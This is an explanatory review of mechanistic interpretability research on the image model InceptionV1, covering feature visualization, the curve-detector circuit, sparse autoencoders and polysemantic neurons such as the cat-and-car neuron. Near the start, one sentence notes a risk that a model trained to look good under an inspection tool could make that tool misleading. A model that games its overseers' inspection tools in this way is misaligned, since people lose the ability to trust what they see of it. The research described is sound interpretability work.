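# Open questions from vision-model interpretability after the field moved to language models

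## How researchers read vision models neuron by neuron

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. Training sets the network's weights, the millions of numbers inside it, by repeatedly adjusting them on examples, and nobody decides what each one is for. Between about 2015 and 2021, a small group of researchers, first at Google and then at OpenAI, tried to work out what the weights do in networks that recognise images. They mostly studied one model, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. Most of those motivated by AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, then moved to language models, leaving many questions about vision only partly answered.

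Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues connected vision-model interpretability to alignment as early as 2018, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They hoped that people who can inspect how a model reaches a decision could train it to make the right decisions for the right reasons. They also saw a risk that training a model to look good under an inspection tool could make the tool misleading.

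### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Each layer turns the grid it receives into a new grid, usually with more numbers at each position. To get one of these numbers, a convolutional layer takes a small window of the incoming grid, multiplies every value in the window by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total by zero. This last step goes by the name of ReLU, for rectified linear unit. For the k-th number at position (x, y),

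$$a_k(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}W_k[i,j,c]\,h_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where $h_c$ is the c-th number at each position of the incoming grid, and i and j run over the window. The weights $W_k$ do not depend on x or y. The layer slides the same window across the whole image, so a pattern that the weights pick out in one corner they pick out everywhere.

The output is a block of numbers with two axes for position and a third for k. A slice of the block at one value of k is a channel. What counts as a neuron in this block is a matter of convention. In *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), Feucht and Bau define a neuron as a unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs a single number. By that definition, every cell in the block is a neuron, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues still used the word that way in 2018, when they spoke of tens of thousands of neurons. By 2020,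 the same circle of researchers used it to mean a whole channel, because all the cells in a channel share their weights and so act as one detector applied in many places. For instance, the block in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer measures 28 × 28 × 480, so it has 376,320 cells but only 480 neurons in the later sense, and the network evaluates each neuron 784 times per image.

### InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, presented InceptionV1 under its competition name, GoogLeNet. It won the classification task of that year's ImageNet challenge, in which a program must sort photographs into 1,000 classes. About a hundred of the classes are dog breeds, so dogs come up often below. The network takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. It begins with three ordinary convolutions, followed by nine larger blocks called Inception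 modules, which researchers call mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. After the last module, the network averages over all positions and applies one final layer of weights to score each class.

Inside a module, the data passes through four parallel branches: a 1×1 window, a 3×3 window, a 5×5 window and a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The module then stacks the branches' output channels, which number 128, 192, 96 and 64 in mixed3b. Large windows over many channels require a lot of computation, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches each start with a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, it reduces 256 channels to 32.

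Distill, the online journal that published most of this research, gave the model's size as about 10,000 neurons, which is a lot for one person to go through but manageable for a group. The outputs of the three early convolutions and the nine modules total only about 5,800 channels, so this approximate figure presumably includes units that the articles seldom discuss, such as the roughly 1,500 channels of the squeezing layers. The first five layers, which the researchers called early vision, have 1,056 channels.

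Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose this model partly for its size, but also because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", which they could not explain in 2018. Any estimate of how readable neural networks are in general has to account for the fact that they chose the model partly for this quality.

### Features, directions and circuits

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the most ambitious phase of the work. Its glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a number that depends on the image. In practice, they meant a direction in a layer, which is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. If $a$ is the list of a layer's activations at one position and $v$ is a list of weights, the feature's value there is $v\cdot a$. A single neuron is the special case in which $v$ has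 one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. They counted a feature as meaningful if it genuinely responds, even if imperfectly, to a property that a person can state, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear.

Although a layer has infinitely many directions, researchers had a limited reason to start from the neuron basis, the description of a layer by its own neurons. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compared neurons with random directions and found that random directions often seem interpretable too, though less often than neurons do. The same article showed a neuron in mixed4e that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

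A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right is responding to two cases of one thing, so the glossary lists it separately. The distinction depends on the word "unrelated", for which nobody had a formal test, so a person looked at the images and judged. Polysemantic neurons spoil the next step of the analysis. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

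A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* describes one that spans four layers and ends in a neuron that detects dog heads in any pose. The circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which suppress each other through negative weights. Later neurons take positive input from both. The researchers had half expected a cruder neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. To test their reading, they removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, and the network began to misclassify animals facing right.

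Reading weights this way is approximate. Many connections pass through one of the squeezing layers, whose channels nobody interprets. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into that layer by those leading out of it and read the product, which leaves out the ReLU in between.

Since about 2023 the usual remedy for polysemantic neurons has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that looks for better directions than the neurons themselves. It takes a layer's activations $h$, computes a longer list $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h+b_{enc})$, and rebuilds the activations from that list as $\hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$. Training minimises

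$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term measures the error of reconstruction and the second, the sum of the sizes of the entries of $z$, pushes most of them to zero. Each activation pattern then becomes a sum of a few learned directions out of a large stock. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, $h$ has 768 entries and $z$ has 8,192, and the reconstruction keeps 99.8% of the variance. A figure like that shows that the copy is faithful; whether a person can make sense of the 8,192 directions is a separate matter. The penalty also has a side effect, which the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes: it shrinks the active entries of $z$ even when the choice of which ones are active stays the same. Some later designs avoid this by fixing the number of active entries instead.

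### Making an image that excites a neuron

To learn what a neuron responds to, a researcher can search a large collection of photographs for the ones that activate it most. But things occur together in photographs, so a neuron that fires for dogs on lawns might be responding to the dog, the fur or the grass. Feature visualization avoids this problem by building an image from scratch, so that whatever appears in it is there because it raised the neuron's activation. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This is gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, except that it changes the image while the weights stay fixed, and it raises a value instead of lowering one.

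Run without restraint, the procedure produces a noisy pattern that excites the neuron strongly and looks like nothing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert linked these patterns to adversarial examples, inputs with slight changes that cause a model to misclassify them, and traced part of the noise to the pooling steps, which leave a checkerboard in the gradient. The remedy is to constrain the image. With an image $I$, a small random transformation $T$ and a penalty $R$, the common methods amount to maximising

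$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\sum_{x,y}a_k\big(x,y;\,T(I)\big)\Big]-\lambda R(I)$$

Researchers have used three kinds of constraint, or regulariser. Frequency penalties either add a term to $R$ that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which suppresses noise but also legitimate sharp edges. Transformation robustness, the average over $T$, requires the image to excite the neuron even after a random shift, rotation or rescaling, which rules out fragile noise patterns. A learned prior restricts the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most photographic results, but nobody can be sure which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

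The 2017 article relied mainly on transformation robustness, shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and rescaling it by up to 5% over 2,560 optimisation steps. It also improved the images considerably by adjusting their component waves instead of separate pixels. It scaled the waves so that coarse and fine ones carried equal energy, and removed the correlations between colours. In principle this changes only the path the optimisation takes, not the best image, but the optimisation never quite finished, and the article could not determine whether the change merely sped it up or also steered it towards smoother images.

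### From DeepDream to the Circuits thread

The basic method dates from 2009. The work that led to the study of InceptionV1's neurons began in June 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism*. They noted that people understood little about why some models work and others do not, and showed images made by amplifying what a network detects. They released the code as DeepDream, and a small art movement grew up around the psychedelic images it produced.

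The 2017 article applied the technique to individual neurons and included a visualization of every channel in the model. Four months later, in March 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used these images as labels. For a given photograph, it showed which neurons were active at each position, each with its synthetic image, and estimated how much each neuron pushed the network towards a class such as "Labrador retriever". In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied the combinations of neuron activations that actually occur. They ran a million photographs through the network, took the activations at one random position from each, arranged them so that similar ones lay close together, and visualized the averages of neighbouring groups. From the resulting map they could explain why adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph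 of a grey whale can change the classification to great white shark.

This work showed what parts of the network respond to, but revealed much less about how the network computes those responses. The Circuits thread, a series of nine short articles published in Distill in 2020 and 2021, aimed to explain that computation. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues on Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team, wrote most of the series. They planned to go through the model neuron by neuron and understand each neuron and its connections. They followed *Zoom In* with a catalogue of every neuron in early vision, sorted into families, and then with studies of particular families and circuits, of methods for displaying weights, and of patterns in how whole layers are organised. Distill labelled the series early-stage exploratory research and invited critical comment from experts in neighbouring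 fields.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues built the opening essay around three claims, which they called "deliberately speculative". They modelled them on the three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

"Zoom In" claims that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. This was in dispute when the essay appeared. Other researchers had published evidence that image classifiers rely mostly on texture or on patterns people cannot see, and that people were misreading neurons that seemed meaningful. The essay based its reply on thousands of hours of looking at neurons and on a general set of tests. Some of the tests came from visual neuroscience. Researchers found the photographs that excited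 a neuron, showed it artificial stimuli, and measured how its response fell as they rotated them. Other tests used the weights to check whether a neuron's inputs and the later neurons that use its output fit the proposed description. The essay conceded that the tests cannot rule out some rare second stimulus that also excites the neuron, and it called polysemantic neurons a major challenge to the programme.

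According to the claim about circuits, weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand. The claim was attractive because it could be proved wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are changed, and few statements about a whole network are that easy to check. But a circuit of a dozen features is a tiny part of the model, and even there the researchers set aside many small weights whose role they did not know. They openly hoped, but had not shown, that enough of these circuits would together explain the network's behaviour.

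The remaining claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. It had the weakest evidence, which the authors called anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features recur in several image models, including one trained on photographs of places rather than objects. They did not think the programme would collapse if the claim proved false, but its purpose would change. If networks share their features, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features once and use it on every later model. Otherwise, each important model needs its own study and has to stay in use long enough to justify it.

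The essay's own summary of progress was that the work had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model".

### What the researchers listed as open

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Olah explained that reverse engineering a network takes two steps, understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. Of roughly 10,000 neurons, the team understood about 3,000 "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. Early vision has 1,056 neurons, so about 850 of the understood neurons were there. That leaves some 2,150 among the 9,000 or so in the rest of the network, or about one in four. Coverage was worst in the last layer, where the team found almost no interpretable neurons, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay that returns to the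 model.

Olah ended with a challenge and a list of questions. The challenge was to understand one network fully. No human being, Olah said, understood any non-trivial neural network, and a single demonstration that it could be done, at whatever cost in effort, would change the debate. InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate. But Olah also asked how anyone would even formalise "fully understand", so the challenge went out without a test for having met it. The other questions were these:

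- **Meaningful features.** When and why do they form? Typical ImageNet models seemed to have them, while some models trained to play Atari games largely did not.
- **Polysemantic neurons.** How common are they, and why do they form? Can a program find them without a person inspecting each neuron? Are there hidden features that nobody sees because each is only ever a small part of many neurons?
- **Universality.** To what extent, and when, do the same features and circuits form in different models?
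- **Architecture and training.** How does the design of a network affect its features and their arrangement? What does training on adversarial examples change? How do features and circuits develop during training?
- **Larger structure.** Do circuits share recurring patterns, as biological networks do? Biologists find such patterns in sparse graphs, and a neural network connects nearly everything to everything. Is there any organisation above the level of the circuit?
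- **Scale.** Can the method cope with very large models, or with many models? Olah suggested grouping circuits into a hierarchy, or studying only the differences between one network and the next.

A question from that period may since have been solved, recast, carried over, or dropped. It is solved if later evidence answers it as the researchers asked it. It is recast if later work shows that it rested on a mistaken premise and a different question replaces it. It is carried over if researchers went on to pursue it in language models, whether or not anyone settled it for vision. It is dropped if nobody has given it sustained work, even if it is a good question. Some questions have split, with one part solved and another dropped, so each part needs its own verdict.

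## Curve detectors and the attempt to explain one circuit completely

The Clarity team came closest to a full explanation with ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. The one paper they had begun grew into a plan for three articles, covering what the neurons respond to, how the weights produce those responses, and how curve detectors compare across models.

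They chose curves because of the dispute over whether networks learn meaningful features at all. Almost everyone accepted that the first layer of an image model learns to detect edges, but many doubted that later neurons detect ears or cars. Curves lie between these in complexity. They are easy to draw, which helps with experiments, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels that a person can trace the connections all the way back to them. But finding curves in natural photographs is hard, and hand-designed computer-vision programs have arguably not solved it. InceptionV1's training rewarded only choosing the right class for an image, not finding curves.

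### What the ten neurons respond to

The ten neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, in an image 224 pixels wide, though they tolerate a wide range of radii. Each has a preferred orientation and responds less as a curve turns away from it. Orientation covers the full 360 degrees because an arch that bulges upwards differs from one that bulges downwards, whereas a straight line looks the same after half a turn. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, but the actual ones leave two large gaps and some smaller ones. This is partly because the layer also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

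Brightness, texture and colour have little effect on how strongly the neurons respond, though they respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. They also respond slightly more when short lines run perpendicular to the curve, an oddity the team named combing.

Curve detectors fire at only about 10% of positions. The one studied most closely is 3b:379, where 379 is the channel number. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200, so its output is usually zero. It fires in 11% of cases, and strong responses are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

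### Seven arguments that they detect curves

The team distinguished four things people may mean when they say that a neuron detects curves: the neuron responds to the curve itself rather than to something that tends to accompany curves, it responds to many kinds of curves, it has no other important function, and its family as a whole covers every orientation. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments, which support these claims to different degrees.

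When the researchers synthesised images to excite a curve detector, they got curves every time, even after adding a term that rewards variety among the images. This is good evidence that the detector responds to curves themselves and not just to something that often appears with them. It also makes a second, equally strong preference unlikely. But it reveals little about weaker responses, since a neuron could respond most to curves and still respond weakly to something unrelated.

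Photographs fill some of that gap by showing how the neuron responds to ordinary images. The team sampled images across its whole range of activation. The images that activated 3b:379 most strongly contained curves close to its preferred shape. Weaker responses came from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values from curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. But many of the images with the strongest responses showed clocks, and photographs alone cannot establish whether the neuron detects curves or clocks.

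The researchers traced each response back to the neuron's inputs. Before the ReLU, a neuron's value is a sum, so each input's share of the total is its activation multiplied by its weight, if one ignores the extra ReLU in the squeezing layer. They used feature visualization to turn these shares into pictures, which showed curves.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and strong responses came almost entirely from curves. Strong responses are so rare, however, that most images with a curve label fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The team argued that the strength of a response should count as well as its frequency. If $p(a)$ is the probability density of activation $a$, the neuron's average output is

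$$\mathbb{E}[a]=\int a\,p(a)\,da$$

and responses near $a$ contribute in proportion to $a\,p(a)$. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

The other 45% is the weakest point in the case for a pure curve detector. The team attributed it, with some reason, to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata was seeing afterimages and could no longer judge faint curves, and pictures of how much each input contributed revealed subtle curves that the labelling had missed. The explanation may well be right, but it relies on the network's own weights to override the human labels, so it is not independent evidence that the neuron responds only to curves.

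Drawings allow more control. The researchers drew curves on various backgrounds and changed the orientation and curvature step by step. Some of these simple drawings, which contained no objects such as clocks or wheels, excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The team also tested angles, in case a neuron needed only a straight line at the right slant. An angle excited the neuron a little when one side lined up with the preferred curve, but the response grew steadily as the corner became rounder. Drawings cannot rule out a response to some shape that nobody thought to draw.

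The curve detectors were also fragile. A barely perceptible change in a curve's orientation or curvature could shift their activation by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility as early as the network's second layer, and suspected that changing individual pixels would have worse effects.

The argument from joint tuning also uses photographs. When someone rotates an image that excites one curve detector, that detector's response fades and the next detector's response rises. A plot of each neuron's activation against the angle forms a bump around the orientation it responds to most, and together the bumps cover the full circle of orientations. This is strong evidence that the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles, but the results would look the same if each neuron also had a rare second function.

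The remaining three arguments rest on weights. The researchers could see from the weights leading into the neurons how they detect curves, and saw no sign that anything else makes them fire. In principle this is the best protection against surprises, because anything that excites a neuron, in any image, has to act through those weights, but the researchers had interpreted only the larger ones.

Later neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors where one would expect, so the network uses the curve detectors' output as information about curves. It may also use that output in other ways, because the curve detectors have many smaller connections to other neurons.

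The last argument is that a person who knows the method can set the weights by hand and get neurons that behave similarly. This argument needs more explanation of the circuit first.

Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron prefers a different orientation, and that any other stimuli that activate them are rare or have weaker effects. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, and this claim is weaker than saying the neurons detect only curves.

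The label is less certain for 4a:406, a neuron one layer later. It at first looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, though they acknowledged that this was a judgement call.

### How the weights build a curve

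The circuit starts with Gabor filters, the small edge and stripe detectors in the first layers. These feed rough line detectors, which feed cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors. These then combine to form the full curve detectors in mixed3b.

Curve detection improves from layer to layer. In conv2d2, the last layer before the Inception modules, some neurons respond to several small nested curves, and others to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. The nested-curve neurons probably help later detectors respond to curves of different radii. By mixed3a there are single-curve detectors, but they also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The team called these weak responses echoes, and they are gone in mixed3b.

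The last step is the easiest to follow. A curve detector in mixed3b is connected to each early detector by a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. A large arch consists of short, slightly curved pieces. For an early detector with the same orientation as the later one, the positive weights therefore form an arch, surrounded by weights that are small or negative. If small curves appear all along the arch, each following its tangent, their contributions add up and the neuron fires.

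Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arch, so a curve that bends the opposite way suppresses the neuron. This is presumably how the echoes disappear. When an early detector's orientation is close to the neuron's but not identical, its positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arch that matches it better.

For a detector with another orientation, the whole pattern turns with it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described this as a case of equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant under a set of transformations if, for each transformation $g$,

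$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image around one position and $f(x)$ lists the activations of the ten curve detectors there. On the left, $g$ rotates the image, and on the right it shifts the list so that each activation moves to the detector for the new orientation. In an ideal family of ten evenly spaced detectors, rotating the image by 36 degrees would move every activation one place along the list.

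The weights show the same symmetry. If $a$ is an earlier neuron, $b$ a later one, and $T$ turns each into its rotated counterpart, then

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

where the 5×5 grid turns too. This greatly reduces what a person has to understand. If ten early detectors fed ten later ones, there would be 100 grids of weights to read, but with perfect symmetry only the angle between the two detectors would matter, and ten grids would determine all the others.

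The symmetry in InceptionV1 is approximate. To illustrate it, the researchers selected four curve detectors with clean weights, spaced 90 degrees apart. A square grid of weights maps onto itself only when rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees, so at other angles the rotated weights can only resemble each other. Olah and colleagues also warned that some families are missing members, and that a member may have slightly different wiring or a small exception. Someone who studies one member and infers the rest will miss those differences.

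To test whether the families of neurons they had described were real, the researchers trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on the same photographs, but forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. If the families were real, similar ones should form in the half with rotated copies. The model did learn curve detectors there, along with counterparts of several other families, including boundary and fur detectors. This shows that curve detectors form under the constraint. It doesn't show that the constraint makes a good classifier, because the researchers had not tuned the model and its accuracy was very low.

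### Writing the circuit by hand

In *Curve Circuits* (January 2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues reported that they had rebuilt the circuit from scratch. Olah made the first version of what they called an "artificial artificial neural network", and Cammarata extended it. Its roughly 50,000 weights came from the rules described above, not from training or copying the original values. Gabor filters feed lines, lines feed early curves, and both feed the final curves. At each step, the researchers placed positive weights along the tangent of the target shape, then repeated the pattern at every orientation.

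The hand-written neurons approximately matched the trained ones when shown the same drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. However, they were less robust to colour and texture, a weakness that matters least on drawings.

In a more demanding test, the team replaced the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and "(mostly)" recovered its performance, according to Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. This test is harder because the replacements have to work on photographs and give later layers usable signals. How much the result proves depends on how badly the network performs without any curve detectors. If removing ten of 480 neurons hardly hurts performance, recovering it is easy.

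Different weights can produce similar responses, so a match in behaviour does not show that the two networks work the same way. The argument is stronger when combined with the reading of the original weights. The researchers found a pattern in the trained network, stated it as a rule, and reproduced most of the behaviour from the rule alone. The last step could easily have failed if they had misread the pattern, and few explanations of neural networks had been tested that way.

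### What the explanation left out

The main gap in the explanation is the large number of small weights. With the squeezing layer multiplied out, a curve detector in mixed3b has 25 weights for each of the 256 channels of mixed3a, or 6,400 in all. The account of lines and early curves covers the strong, orderly weights but leaves out many of the others. Thousands of these can matter together even if each matters little, and they may partly explain why the trained neurons handle colour and texture better than the hand-written neurons do.

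The small weights could also make a curve detector fire for a rare second reason, so ruling that out would require accounting for them as well.

The team had several possible explanations for combing, the neurons' preference for lines perpendicular to the curve, but none was clearly the best. The preference may come from the training photographs, since wheels and clocks have spokes or markings at right angles to their rims. It may help with detecting fur, or perpendicular lines may simply give the neuron more contrast with the curve. Or it may be a side effect of the wiring, since perpendicular lines suppress edge detectors in an earlier layer and the network may reuse that arrangement. Combing also appears in other models and in straight-line detectors, so its cause probably lies outside this circuit.

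*200 COP in MI* proposed projects on some of the remaining questions. One was to add colour to the hand-written detectors and measure how much more performance this recovers. Another was to write other early circuits by hand, which would show whether curves were an unusually easy case. A harder project was to apply causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that replaces whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour persists. Nanda expected this to take real conceptual work, because it is much harder to control what differs between two images than between two sentences. Another project was to save copies of InceptionV1 during training to see whether curve detectors appear suddenly.

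The team never published the third article in the series, which was to cover curve detectors across models. Its only published work on that subject is a set of examples from a few other networks.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing orientations

The next substantial study of the curve detector family came from outside the original team. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers of early vision to see whether learned directions would reveal features that are not apparent from individual neurons. The curve detectors made a good test because earlier work had described them thoroughly.

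Gorton took activations from ten positions in each training photograph and trained on five billion activations in total. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. In the two Inception modules, each autoencoder covered only one branch, partly to save computation and partly because a feature seemed likely to stay within the branch whose window suited it best. The table gives the number of learned directions per neuron and the strength of the penalty λ.

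| Layer | Part covered | Directions per neuron | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | whole layer | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| conv2d1 | whole layer | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | whole layer | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 96 neurons, including the curve detectors, and its autoencoder had eight times as many directions (768). Gorton tested these directions on the same kind of drawn curves that the Clarity team had used. Some directions closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to intermediate orientations that no single neuron responded to.

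An autoencoder's only input is the activity of existing neurons, so the layer already contained the information about those orientations, spread over several neurons. The original list of ten was incomplete because it described the neurons that detect curves cleanly but left out curve features that no single neuron represents.

The double curve neurons seem to be part of this. One of them, 3b:359, contributed mainly to three learned directions. Two detected one curve each, and the third still detected both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell and those of the two single-curve directions rose, as expected if the double-curve direction is an artefact. But the experimenter chooses the penalty, and a trend over three settings does not establish which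 description the network uses.

Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the Clarity team had been unable to categorise, also split into directions for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A mixed3b neuron that detects boundaries with fur on one side contributed to both a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton sampled photographs from ten equal intervals between zero and each direction's highest activation, to avoid being misled by the strongest examples. The individual splits are convincing, but the paper, which describes itself as a very early report, does not measure how often such splits succeed.

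Gorton later corrected the assumption about branches. An autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b found many features that spread across several branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. The features found earlier remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on a single branch will miss others, as will a person who looks only at the ten curve neurons.

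### Separate detectors or one continuous surface

The extra detectors leave open how many curve detectors the network has. Orientation is continuous, so curves have no natural set of ten or twenty angles. The network may represent orientation as one continuous quantity, which the neurons sample at particular angles.

The tuning curves make this easy to picture. Let $\theta$ be the orientation of a curve and $\theta_k$ the preferred orientation of neuron $k$. If every neuron has roughly the same bump-shaped response $f$, then

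$$a(\theta)=\big(a_1(\theta),\ldots,a_{10}(\theta)\big),\qquad a_k(\theta)\approx f(\theta-\theta_k)$$

As the curve turns through 360 degrees, the list $a(\theta)$ of detector activations traces a closed loop in a space of ten dimensions. If the curve's radius changes too, the loop widens into a curved surface. Each detector is a direction pointing towards one part of this surface, and a curve oriented between the preferred orientations of two neighbouring detectors partly activates both.

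Work on language models has since made this a general question about sparse autoencoders. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, used artificial data with known shapes, such as spheres and Möbius strips, to study how straight directions capture curved surfaces. There were three outcomes. In shattering, each point on the surface gets its own direction. In compact capture, a few directions act as shared coordinates for the whole surface. In dilution, which lies between these, a moderate number of directions each cover a region and partly overlap.

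Goodfire's researchers found dilution in real networks. In one example, a surface represents temperature, with a direction for cold weather active at one end and a direction for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are correct, but neither shows that there is a scale. The researchers therefore grouped directions by how they fire together and examined the space that each group spans. This way, they recovered a range of surfaces in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B without specifying them in advance.

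The curve family looks a lot like dilution, with overlapping bumps that each cover part of a circle, but Goodfire studied a different kind of network, and the evidence from InceptionV1 fits both views. Gorton's extra directions could be distinct features that superposition had hidden, or further samples from the same loop. One way to find out would be to train autoencoders of increasing size. The number of curve features found should level off if the network has a fixed set, and keep growing if larger autoencoders are dividing a continuous surface more finely. Gorton used only one size per layer, so the results don't show which view is right.

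The model with 16 forced rotations slightly supports the continuous view, since its curve detectors formed at a spacing that the designers had picked. The weights in InceptionV1 also slightly support it because, to the extent that they depend only on the angle between two detectors, a single rule based on that angle describes them better than a list of ten cases. But a smooth rule leaves out InceptionV1's uneven spacing and double curve neurons, so a complete account would need to include these as well as the rule.

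### The outcome

The work on curve detectors showed that people can read an algorithm off trained weights. Researchers found the main method InceptionV1 uses to detect curves and rebuilt it well enough to get similar behaviour. The more ambitious attempt to explain the circuit completely was abandoned with the small weights, the handling of colour and texture, and combing still unexplained. A planned comparison across models was also dropped.

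There may be no fixed set of curve detectors to count, because the number may depend on the tool used. Researchers now ask instead whether groups of features are pieces of continuous surfaces. This question has carried over to language models, but nobody has yet settled it for the ten curve-detecting neurons, where it would be easiest to check.

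## The cat-and-car neuron and the theory of superposition

The curve circuit was readable largely because each neuron in it had roughly one meaning. Deeper in InceptionV1, researchers found many neurons that seemed to have several. The best-known example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, written 4e:55.

The neuron first attracted attention in 2017, when *Feature Visualization* looked for the different things that can excite a single neuron. Optimising one image shows only one of them, so the researchers optimised several images at once and penalised resemblance between them. For one neuron in mixed5a, this produced various kinds of ball, which are easy to see as one idea. For 4e:55, it produced cats, foxes and cars. The researchers concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network, but admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose better ones.

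In 2020, Olah and colleagues described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the idea that cats and cars might share some property, because the synthetic images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". This argument depends heavily on the images, and the 2017 article had warned that the penalty for resemblance can add unrelated objects to them, such as eyes. A person also still has to judge whether two objects have anything in common.

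A neuron like this makes the weights around it hard to interpret. If its activation is $a$ and it connects to a later neuron with weight $w$, it adds $wa$ to that neuron's total, whatever caused the activation. Suppose the later neuron responds to furry bodies and to wheels. A positive weight could mean that a cat's face is evidence for a furry body, or that a car's front is evidence for a wheel. But it also makes a cat's face count as evidence for a wheel, which is presumably an accident that other weights have to cancel. If each neuron has five meanings, a connection between two of them stands for 25 relations, and a path through three has 125 possible readings. Removing the neuron to test an explanation doesn't help much, since that removes all its meanings at once.

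### The car detector that spread into dog neurons

Olah and colleagues thought they had found a place where the network creates polysemantic neurons. One neuron in mixed4c detects cars, with positive weights from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom. This neuron fed into several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, although the researchers had expected to find another car detector there.

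This network had already separated cars from everything else before it mixed them with dogs, so difficulty telling the two apart does not explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so a later layer could tell which is present from the combination of active neurons, and the network would not need a separate neuron for cars.

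The weights show where the car neuron's output goes, but they don't establish that later layers recover the car information or that training produced this arrangement because it saved neurons. Both ideas were plausible guesses based on one circuit, and in 2026 researchers re-examined the interpretation of this circuit and of 4e:55.

### How a network can store more features than dimensions

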